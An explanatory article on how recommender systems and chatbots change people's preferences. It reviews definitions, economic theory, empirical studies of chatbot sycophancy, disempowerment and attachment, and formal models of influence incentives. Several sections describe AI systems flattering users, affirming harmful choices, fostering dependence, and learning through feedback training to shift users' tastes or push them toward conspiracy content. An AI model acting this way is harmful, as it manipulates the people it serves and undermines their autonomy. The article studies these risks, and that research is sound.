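# Preference change caused by AI systems

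## What a preference is and when it has changed

Preference change caused by AI systems is a change in what people want that results from using those systems. The systems most often discussed are chatbots and recommender systems (software that selects and ranks the items a user sees, usually based on past behaviour). Companies build both to serve people's preferences, but using them can also change those preferences. Researchers in philosophy, economics, psychology and computer science have begun to ask how this happens, when it is acceptable, and what it means for attempts to build AI that acts on human preferences. The answers depend heavily on how one defines a preference.

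Suppose a woman who has listened to jazz for twenty years subscribes to a music streaming service whose recommender queues something else whenever an album ends. Eight months later she plays mostly ambient electronic music, and when a friend puts on one of her old favourites, she finds it fussy. She may now rank ambient music above jazz. Or she may rank the two as she always would have, and has only discovered ambient music, fallen into the habit of letting the queue run, or started a job that calls for quiet background music. Her listening history would look much the same in each case.

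### Choice, report and ranking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. A desire concerns a single object, so a listener can strongly want both jazz and ambient music and still rank one above the other.

Economists usually infer the ranking from choices. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. His work inspired the term "revealed preference" for a preference inferred from what someone chooses. Survey researchers instead ask people what they prefer, and the answers are called stated preferences. Many philosophers hold that the ranking is a state of mind that lies behind both the choice and the answer. Strohmaier and Messerli take this view in *Preference Change* (2023), a short book on how decision theory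 should handle the subject. One of their reasons is that people use preferences to explain behaviour ("she plays Bowie because she prefers Bowie"), and a preference that only redescribed the behaviour could not explain it.

The listener's choices, reports and mental ranking can all disagree. Her listening history is mostly ambient music, but she chose few of the tracks. When her friend asks, she says she prefers jazz, perhaps because she does or perhaps because she would like to be someone who does. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people may misreport their preferences and that the phrasing of a question can affect the answer. Choices can also mislead, because a person who picks A may prefer A and choose well, or prefer B and choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed formally in 2018 that an observer cannot determine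 both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality without adding normative assumptions. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which lottery prize they win. It is therefore most workable to treat a preference as the mental ranking, and choices and reports as evidence about it.

Recommender systems rely almost entirely on users' choices. According to Franklin and colleagues, the industry has largely given up systems that include users' own ratings, because those systems predicted behaviour less well. A common technique, collaborative filtering, assumes that a user's preferences resemble those of people with similar behaviour or backgrounds. Such a system can accurately predict what the listener will play next, even if its data don't show whether she prefers ambient music to everything else or just doesn't skip it.

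Franklin and colleagues define a preference more widely than as a ranking, to include any mental process, conscious and reflective or unconscious and automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking for something. Much of what a feed or a playlist acts on is automatic, and a definition limited to considered comparisons would miss a liking that the person has never noticed. But the wider definition also includes desires, emotional reactions and habits, so a craving that lasts ten minutes counts as a preference and its passing counts as a preference change. It also leaves out the comparison between options. The listener could come to like ambient music more without liking it more than jazz, and only a ranking shows the difference. Defining preferences as rankings avoids both problems and can still include automatic preferences, because ranking one option above another doesn't require awareness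 of doing so.

### What else can change

Preference change in the strict sense is a change in the ranking itself. Several other changes produce the same behaviour.

People's choices can change while their preferences stay the same, most often because their beliefs change. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may switch brands if she stops believing that, though she wants healthy teeth as much as before. Choices also change when options do, as when a record label withdraws its jazz catalogue from a streaming service and subscribers play something else, or when an injured runner takes up swimming but would still rather run. Moods can affect choices for a while, as when a mourner cannot bear cheerful songs for a week. Other choices are habits. A commuter who opens the same news app every morning may never have compared it with anything, and so does not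 miss it when his phone breaks.

These boundaries are not sharp. Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that people on average come to prefer activities they find easier, so the runner's injury may in time alter her ranking as well as her routine. Habits can also become likings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows hunger and similar bodily states to count as "visceral" preferences, which would make some moods short-lived preference changes. Still, if a change is temporary or external rather than a new ranking, the old behaviour should return once the catalogue is restored, the leg heals or the week passes.

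Decision theory offers a way to distinguish beliefs from preferences. In the standard theory, an action's expected utility is found by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its utility, a number for how much the person wants it, and adding the results. Strohmaier and Messerli use the example of applying to a university. Suppose a student thinks her chance of acceptance is 0.4, and that acceptance has a utility of 20 and a wasted application −10. The expected utility of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is higher than the 0 for not applying, so she applies. If she instead thinks her chance is 0.3, the expected utility falls to −1 and she does not apply, though only her belief about her chances has changed. If her estimate stays at 0.4 but the utility of acceptance falls from 20 to 10, the expected utility is −2, and she does not apply because she cares less about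 going. An observer would see the same behavior in both cases.

Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference derived if the person holds it because of another preference and a belief, and fundamental if no other preference justifies it. Someone who prefers the lottery ticket in a person's left hand after learning that it is the winning one has a derived preference. A preference for the smell of old books over the smell of Chanel No. 5 is probably fundamental, because even if one can explain how it arose, it isn't derived from anything else the person wants. Strict preference change is a change in fundamental preferences.

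Information can also change a fundamental preference. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of someone she loved and loses her taste for company. The news changes what she wants, rather than showing her that parties are a poor means to something she still wants. The example matters for recommender systems and chatbots because they affect people mainly by showing them things. Even if a system only supplied information, it may have changed a fundamental preference and not just a belief.

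### Preferences about preferences

People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. Franklin and colleagues mention people who notice racist or sexist instincts in themselves and wish they did not have them. The listener might have a milder meta-preference if she enjoys ambient music but wishes she still loved jazz.

A preference-change preference concerns how a preference comes about. The listener might be content to love ambient music if a friend had taught her to hear it, but resent the same taste if she found that a company had cultivated it to keep her subscribed. So a person can object to how she acquired a new preference even if the preference itself satisfies her meta-preferences. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument against subliminal influence, which is roughly that someone unaware of the process that gave her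 a preference cannot correctly understand why she has it.

Even theories meant to avoid meta-preferences contain them. Many writers say that serving a person's interest means respecting the preferences she would have with full information, no pressure and enough time to think. Franklin and colleagues reply that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences, which some people would reject because they feel that their true preferences show in emotion, not in calm. They also caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

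### Whether rankings ever really change

All of this assumes that fundamental preferences change. In a well-known economics paper, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that economists can do without this assumption. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes, including implicit prices.

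Music is their leading example. In their model people do not want records as such. They want "music appreciation", which they produce for themselves out of time and skill:

M = f(t, S)

Here M is the appreciation a person gets, t is the time she spends listening, and S is her stock of "consumption capital", the training and experience that let her appreciate what she hears. Past listening adds to S. As S grows, an hour of listening yields more appreciation, so each unit of appreciation takes less time. Stigler and Becker call this time a shadow price. When it falls, people consume more, as they do when the price of an ordinary good falls. On this account, eight months of queued ambient music trained the listener's ear but did not change her underlying tastes.

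They apply the reverse argument to heroin, where present use depletes the capital and raises the future cost of "euphoria". If an addict's demand for euphoria responds little enough to that cost, heroin use grows even as the euphoria shrinks. In their account, advertising leads consumers to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product yields more of what they already want, and fashion serves a constant wish for social distinction. The model also has testable consequences. For example, attachment to music should grow more strongly in the young, who have more years left to enjoy the skill they acquire.

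Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis that tastes are fixed cannot be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. Strohmaier and Messerli find it less useful than Stigler and Becker claim. Models with changing preferences usually include fixed-preference models as a special case, so generality cannot favour fixed tastes. Simplicity might, but explaining heroin addiction with fixed tastes requires assumptions about euphoria, euphoric capital and suitably unresponsive demand, which can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Heroin also acts on the nervous system, and if preferences are states of that system, it would be surprising if the drug left all of them unchanged.

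*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, "Mr. B.", who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and especially the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and began to play almost nothing but Johnny Cash. Whenever the stimulators ran down or switched off by accident, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

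Accumulated listening skill does not come and go with a battery's charge. A defender of fixed tastes could still reply that the production function in Stigler and Becker's general model includes "all other inputs", and that electric current is one of them. But that reply makes the theory compatible with any observation. The case concerns only one man, and Mantione and colleagues consider that relief from his illness may have made him more confident and drawn him to music that suited his new self-image. But increased confidence would be unlikely to disappear the moment the current stopped.

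The philosophical version of the fixed-taste view says that people change what they value as a means, but never what they value as an end. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, the opening argument of a series of essays on value change and AI, illustrates this view with two examples. Someone who likes chocolates and believes there are some in a yellow box will value the box, and will lose interest on finding it empty. Garry, who has worked at appreciating poetry until he loves it, may only have discovered another way to get pleasure. Ammann accepts the account of the box but doubts the account of Garry. She replies that one can always posit a deeper value that stayed fixed, so doing so explains nothing, since knowing that Garry seeks pleasure does not help anyone predict whether he will come to like jazz.

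Her own test is whether the person could have turned out differently. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may decide that only a strong state keeps the peace. If experience settles which, the adult's values were not already present in the child. A reader of the series objected that the values we hold as ends are by definition those we do not want to lose, so any value that changes must have been instrumental. But the same reader conceded that actual people are not coherent enough to have immutable ends, which leaves the objection as a view about how people ought to be.

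Strict preference change does happen, but economists are right to be suspicious of claims that it has. Strohmaier and Messerli themselves warn that it is too easy to postulate a change of preference whenever behaviour is puzzling. In the listener's case, a trained ear is a serious alternative explanation, and her history of plays alone cannot rule it out.

### Systems that learn from people's responses

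AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want or intend. Much of it concerns systems that developers train by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. The rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. For a recommender system, the reward might be a click or a minute of viewing. Chatbot developers often use human feedback. People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers then train the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly.

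In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that designers can seldom write down a complete and correct objective for a machine. He argues that the machine should instead aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and learn about them mainly from human behaviour. One of the open problems he lists is that these preferences can change, so a machine could also achieve this aim by making people easier to satisfy.

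Stuart Russell gave the best-known warning on the subject in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Social media companies typically design the algorithms that select content to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. Russell argued that, besides learning what each user likes, such an algorithm can score higher by changing users so that their clicks become more predictable, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable in this respect. The algorithm learns to modify the user's mind as it would any other part of its environment. Introducing a user to a channel she would have enjoyed all along also raises clicks, but it changes only what she knows, and Russell made the stronger claim that the algorithm changes what she wants.

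## How AI systems change preferences, and the evidence for each route

AI systems can change people's preferences by choosing what they see, as the algorithm does in Russell's example. A person may also try something because an app made it easy and come to like it, adopt a chatbot's opinion of her boyfriend, or grow attached to the chatbot itself. Researchers have run experiments on all of these routes, but many of the experiments measured beliefs or behaviour instead of preferences, and few followed people for long.

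### The four-part causal framework

Franklin and colleagues proposed a causal framework with four parts: preference, behaviour, capability and choice architecture. Capability includes psychological skills, such as knowledge, attention and willpower, and physical ones, such as strength and stamina. Choice architecture, a term from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, means the environment in which a person acts, including time, place, resources, and what other people do and approve of.

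Behaviour affects preference, capability and choice architecture, and all three affect behaviour. People act on their preferences, but they also come to prefer things they have done. Practice builds skill, and people tend to avoid what they find difficult. People's surroundings affect what they do, and their actions change those surroundings. The remaining links run one way. Choice architecture affects capability, because people learn more in some environments than in others, and both choice architecture and capability affect preference directly. A preference can therefore change a person's skills or surroundings only through her behaviour.

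The jazz listener's preferences might change over the eight months as follows. When an album ends, the streaming service queues an ambient track, which is a change in her choice architecture. She is cooking and lets it play, so her behaviour changes before her preference does. After some weeks she can follow slow shifts in texture that she used to miss, which is a gain in capability. Because the music is easier to listen to, she starts to like it and then to search for it. The recommender records her searches and plays and queues more ambient music, so she hears less jazz and gets less practice at listening to it.

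A recommender can change what it offers one person after every track, whereas a record shop responds to what its customers buy slowly and for all of them at once. Franklin and colleagues warn that the two-way link between preference and behaviour can then produce a runaway feedback loop, in which each round of recommendations moves the user's preferences a little further.

The framework doesn't specify how strong or how fast any of these effects are, and most of the evidence that Franklin and colleagues cite comes from general research on behaviour, not from studies of AI. The framework also has no separate category for beliefs. It puts knowledge under capability and beliefs about an action's consequences under motivation, which Franklin and colleagues count as part of preference. It therefore treats the shopper who switches toothpaste when she stops believing that fluoride works as having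 changed her preference, although she hasn't in the strict sense. The experiments on each route therefore need a further check for whether people's wants changed or only their information.

### What recommenders show people

A recommender affects people through the items it offers and often through a number beside each item predicting how much the user will like it. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) tested whether the number alone could change what people thought of something they had just watched.

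In the first experiment, 206 people watched a television episode that was new to them and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers showed six of the seven groups a made-up rating of either 1.5 or 4.5 and presented it as a recommender's prediction for them. Some participants saw it before the episode and some afterwards, and some read that the recommender was still at an early stage of development. The seventh group saw no prediction. In a second experiment, the researchers took predictions from a working recommender and shifted them up or down. A third experiment used jokes, and each participant saw predictions shifted by several different amounts.

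The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), reports that people's ratings moved towards the number they had seen, and that the effect grew linearly with the size of the shift in that number. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was. People therefore seem to have treated the number as information, either about the programme or about their own taste. If it had worked only by bringing a high or low figure to mind, its source should not have mattered.

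The experiments measured stated preferences, and only immediately after people had watched or read something. A viewer deciding between a rating of 3 and 4 may choose the number closer to the one on the screen without having enjoyed the episode any more. Adomavicius and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people re-rated films they had already seen. Their ratings were consistent when they saw no prediction, but tended to move up or down when the researchers showed them a "prediction" one point above or below their old rating. Because they had watched the films beforehand, the number could have affected only how they remembered or reported the experience. A rating of one item also doesn't show whether the person now prefers it to something they used to like more.

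Even if only people's reports change, the distorted ratings go back into the recommender as data about what people like, as Adomavicius and colleagues point out. The distortion also makes the system look more accurate than it is, because people's ratings drift towards its predictions. A company or an outsider could exploit the effect to push particular products.

Later work moved from the laboratory to real services. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment on a film recommendation platform. To separate the effect of a recommendation from the system's ability to predict what users would like, the researchers took films that the platform's algorithm rated as equally suitable for a given user and recommended a random subset of them. Recommending a film raised consumption by more than exposure alone could explain. The researchers measured users' beliefs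 about the films and whether they watched them. The result can be explained without a change in taste, since a user who has always wanted good thrillers could learn from a recommendation that a certain film may be one.

None of these experiments tests whether months of exposure produce a new ranking, as in the jazz listener's story. Experiments with social media feeds mostly concern political attitudes, and simulations of recommenders depend on the programmer's assumptions about how tastes respond to exposure. There is good experimental evidence that recommenders change what people report and consume, but weaker evidence that they change what people want.

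### Advice in conversation

A chatbot can not only show someone an item, as a recommender does, but also give reasons for wanting it in reply to what the person has just said about her life. Cheng (2025) reports that nearly half of the respondents under 30 in one survey had used AI for relationship advice. Cheng argues that asking for such advice carries different risks from asking factual questions, because people who ask about a quarrel often hope for an outside opinion. If the chatbot takes their side, they may mistake its agreement for an independent judgement and act on a selective account of what happened.

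A study by Stanford computer scientists, published in *Science*, found that chatbots were overly agreeable about personal dilemmas and often affirmed what users had done even when it was harmful or illegal (Stanford, 2026). Users became more convinced that they were in the right and less empathetic towards others, yet they preferred the agreeable AI. Their greater conviction is a change in belief about right and wrong, but it could easily affect what they want to do next. For example, someone who becomes surer that her sister owes her an apology may stop wanting to make up. The preference for the agreeable AI does not by itself show that users' preferences about advisers had changed.

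In many of these conversations the user already holds the view that the chatbot supports, so researchers should look for changes in how strongly the user holds it as well as changes of side. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested how the detail and confidence of AI answers affect beliefs in an experiment with 304 people. They recorded a "belief switch" when someone changed sides and a "belief shift" when someone became more or less convinced. The same distinction applies to preferences. A person can go from slightly preferring to leave her job to being set on leaving, without changing how she ranks the options. Experiments on political persuasion provide separate evidence on how far a chatbot can move someone who starts out opposed.

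These experiments don't show how often people hand their judgement to a chatbot in ordinary life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for three kinds of "disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, illustrates the three kinds with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort her beliefs by leading her to think that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her into the view that economic needs should come before nature, contrary to her own values. Or it might draft a public comment for her that misstates her position, so that her action doesn't fit her values. The second case is the closest to preference change in the strict sense.

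Because transcripts seldom reveal a person's own values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for such distortion. Claude models graded this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

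In the value-judgement cases, users almost always asked for the verdict themselves, typically whether they were wrong or whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable. The chatbot called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or told the user to leave, and the user rarely objected. Most of these conversations did not escalate, unlike those about false beliefs, in which users tended to make their stories more elaborate each time the chatbot confirmed them.

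Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted out of line with their values in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no distorted value judgements. This is weak evidence that values stay the same, because the method could detect a changed value only if the user noticed the change and mentioned it in the same conversation.

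The analysis shows how often people are in a position to be influenced. It cannot show whether their preferences changed or for how long, because the researchers saw single conversations and did not follow the same person over time. The grading is also rough. The model's grade was within one level of a human's in more than 95 per cent of test cases, but this is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels. Anthropic describes the influence of AI on personal matters as helpful in the vast majority of cases, which is compatible with these rates.

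In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average where users had taken on false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false, but well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The chatbot may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have been leaving ratings.

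### Acting first and preferring afterwards

Persuasion tries to change a person's mind before she acts. In Franklin and colleagues' framework, behaviour and preference influence each other, so a person can also do something for no particular reason and want it afterwards. Older experiments on this route usually let people choose an item and then measured whether they liked it more, but this design can produce a statistical artefact that looks like a change of preference. The experimenter can reduce this risk by deciding what people do.

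Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then ignored the choice and assigned partners at random, so many people got the partner they had not wanted. Each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes, and everyone knew whether their partner was a person or an AI. One experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers could analyse answers from 944 people across the two experiments.

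Afterwards, participants said whether they would rather talk to an AI companion or a human stranger the next time something important happened. The AI was the choice of 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared both among people who had originally wanted an AI and among those who had wanted a human.

The participants' first choices suggest that talking to an AI did little to increase their preference for one. Of the 529 people who talked to an AI, 358 (68 per cent) had wanted one from the start, and that share hardly rose afterwards. Among the 415 who talked to a human, the share wanting an AI fell from 62 per cent to 45.5 per cent. Most of the gap between the groups came from people who met a stranger and became more willing to talk to strangers. The comparison is rough, because the first question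 was about the experience they had just recalled and the second was about a future one. Still, the experiments support the general claim that people come to favour what they have just done, whether or not it involves an AI.

The participants' beliefs also changed. After talking to an AI, people rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Those who had wanted a human rated the AI's support as highly afterwards as those who had chosen the AI had expected to. People who talked to a stranger found the stranger much less judgemental than they had feared. Someone who wants to be understood and learns where she can find understanding has changed a derived preference, though her fundamental preference for being understood may be the same.

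People rated the AI above human partners in empathy and enjoyment only if they had chosen it, even though a language model graded its replies as equally empathetic to those who had not. Yet the preferences of people who had not wanted the AI still shifted towards it after the conversation, compared with those of similar people who talked to a human, so an experience can shift a preference without being especially good.

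The shift may not last. Participants answered immediately after the five minutes, when the conversation was still fresh. Shi and colleagues also note that people who had just received the opposite of what they asked for may have answered strategically, to get the partner they wanted. Shi and colleagues used a longer trial to address these limitations.

### Twenty-eight days of conversation with ChatGPT

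Shi and colleagues ran the trial with OpenAI, which gave them access to the conversations. Participants used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss a personal topic each day, a non-personal topic each day, or anything they liked. They also varied whether people typed or spoke, for purposes unrelated to preferences. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis covers 981 who completed enough of the tasks.

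On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could pick a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference, and could pick more than one. The researchers counted how many picked a chatbot and how many picked a human, whether online or in person.

| Assigned conversations | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
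|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and fell by 1.2 points in the non-personal group, a difference of 12.8 points. Among all participants, it rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent.

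Members of the non-personal group used ChatGPT every day for the same month but became no more inclined to confide in it, so familiarity with the product cannot explain the change in the other groups. The open-ended group resembles ordinary use. Nobody told its members to discuss their feelings, and only about a tenth of their conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43 per cent in the personal group. Even so, the share choosing AI rose by 9.5 points. Their move away from humans was smaller, and was statistically indistinguishable from the small decline in the non-personal group.

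On the first day, 31.6 per cent of the personal group already chose AI, compared with 20.2 per cent of the non-personal group, a larger difference than chance would usually produce between groups of about 330 people. After Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's first answer, the odds of choosing AI on day 28 were still about three times as high in the personal group. But more than half of those who enrolled are missing from the analysis. If people who disliked confiding in a machine were more likely to drop out when they had to do it daily, the personal group would contain too many people who were open to it.

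People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings, expressed affection or showed empathy were more likely to choose AI at the end and less likely to choose a human. The same was true of people who shared more problems and sought more support. These correlations don't establish the cause. The chatbot's affection may have led people to prefer AI, or people who were already warming to the chatbot may have talked in ways that brought out its affection.

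Of all the studies here, this one comes closest to measuring a ranking before and after use of an AI system. But participants could choose both a human and AI, so a person who added the chatbot may still have put her friends first. At the end, many more people in the personal group chose a human than chose AI. Participants stated their preferences, but the researchers didn't observe whom they turned to. The change was present on day 28, when participants had just finished a month of daily conversations, and there was no later survey to measure whether it lasted.

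### Attachment to a chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports another month-long trial, which varied how the chatbot behaved, whereas Shi and colleagues varied what people talked about. The trial tested the effects of an AI acting as though it wants a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, sharing things about itself and showing interest in the user's life.

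Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to control how sociable the model was. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to those numbers to strengthen a trait in the model's answers. Multiplying the vector by a larger or smaller number changes the strength of the trait, and subtracting the vector produces the opposite trait. The researchers applied their vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five strengths from −1, which made it cold and formal, to +1, which made it intensely sociable. At 0 the model behaved as usual. They chose this method over written instructions because it allows small adjustments and because users cannot easily talk the model out of its manner.

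In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional or political topics, and to a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations. A second trial with 1,506 other people used the same versions and topics, but each person had only one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

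Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from the psychology of addiction between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker may crave cigarettes he hardly enjoys. The researchers measured liking by asking people after each conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the AI was from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended.

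At the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions somewhat less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions much more helpful than the others.

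People came to want the AI more even as they enjoyed it less. Averaged over the month, sadness at parting was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI. It rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and faster with the more sociable versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The feeling that the AI understood them was also stronger with the sociable versions, but it declined over the same period.

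A person could feel sad at the end of a conversation without their preferences having changed. A more direct measure of preference was how much people intended to seek AI companionship in future. Allowing for their answers before the trial, this was 5.8 points higher on the 100-point scale after a month with relationship-seeking AI than after a month with relationship-avoiding AI. It was also 7.5 points higher among people who had discussed emotional topics than among those who had discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues used a different model, different people and a different question from the 28-day ChatGPT trial, but in both trials personal conversation increased people's wish for more of it.

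The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. The odds of doing so were about twice those after a single conversation, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. The goodbye rate did not differ on average between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. People said goodbye most often to the moderately sociable version, but also fairly often to the coldest one, and some of the people who did felt worse for it.

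Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of about 0.5. They were lower at 1, where the AI's displays of feeling seem to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues compared 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found them becoming more relationship-seeking by about a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a strength of roughly 0.3. Ordinary chatbots were therefore already close to the strength with the greatest effect, and making them more relationship-seeking could increase attachment before it began to put people off.

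Participants also varied widely around the averages. Liking and wanting both rose for 45 per cent of them and both fell for 18 per cent. Another 14 per cent liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23 per cent wanted it more while liking it less, and Kirk and colleagues treat this last pattern as a possible sign of dependence. These figures include people who used the cold versions, so the AI's sociable manner explains only part of the pattern. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person wants the AI more while liking it less. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate is one in 11.

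A month of conversations with AI brought no measurable benefit to wellbeing. Standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing showed no difference between people who used relationship-seeking AI and those who used relationship-avoiding AI. People felt slightly better straight after talking to the sociable versions, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. But they did no worse than people who had only one conversation, so the result is better evidence that they missed a benefit than that they were harmed.

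Giving the AI a memory of past conversations also made little difference to most outcomes, even though people noticed it. A single conversation with a relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on the wish for companionship a month later. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on repeated exposure. They may be right, but the two groups also differed in how recently they had used the AI. People who had one conversation answered a month after it, while those who had a month of conversations answered when the month had just ended. A follow-up after a month without the AI might have shown that the daily users' wish for companionship had faded too.

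## Why a system trained on feedback can gain from changing its users

In the month-long chatbot trials, researchers set the chatbot's manner or the topic. In a commercial product, much of the system's behaviour comes from training, which reinforces whatever scores well. If some preferences are easier to satisfy or predict than others, training can produce a system that moves its users towards the easier ones, even though nobody designed it to.

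Suppose the jazz listener's streaming service trains its recommender to maximise the number of tracks she plays to the end. She is choosy about jazz and finishes six tracks in ten. People who like ambient music tend to leave it on, and finish nine in ten. Over a thousand tracks, a recommender that serves her existing taste scores about 600. Another might use the first hundred tracks to get her used to ambient music. She finishes only twenty of those, but then finishes 810 of the remaining nine hundred, for a total of 830. If the recommender tries both approaches during training, training will favour the second. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants her taste to change and the software has no concept of taste. Russell's warning about click-through has the same structure, except that the relevant difference between users is how predictable they are.

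### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the AI, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores the results and never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped the assumption of a fixed reward function. They call their version a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, and write it as

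M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of world states and A the set of actions. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, which scores the AI's actions as the person would in that state. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action a. An action can therefore change both the world and the person's reward function.

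The cognitive state θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so a change in θ is not always a preference change in the strict sense. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to treat a change in belief only as a new reward function. They define the term broadly because current methods for learning what people want from their feedback cannot fully separate beliefs from preferences.

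The model leaves open which of a person's reward functions the AI should maximise, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidates. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning have in effect already picked one of them. They count clicks or minutes as these occur, so the user scores each step according to her cognitive state at that moment. The total, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, is

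U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

where H is the horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up the reward.

Carroll and colleagues define an AI's influence on a person by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways her reward function could develop, relative to inaction. They say a training objective creates an influence incentive only when every policy that is best by that objective influences her.

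The definition includes side effects, so an objective that rewarded an AI only for acting at random would create an influence incentive if random actions happened to shift people's tastes. Some other researchers say there is an incentive only when changing the person is a means to a higher score. The broader definition is more useful for judging what will happen to users, and the narrower one for explaining why. Both require knowing what would have happened if the AI had not acted, and it is not obvious what inaction means for a feed that has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

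### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing him the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he recovers as soon as the system stops. Bob currently wants never to see such content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but as a conspiracy theorist he would always want to see it.

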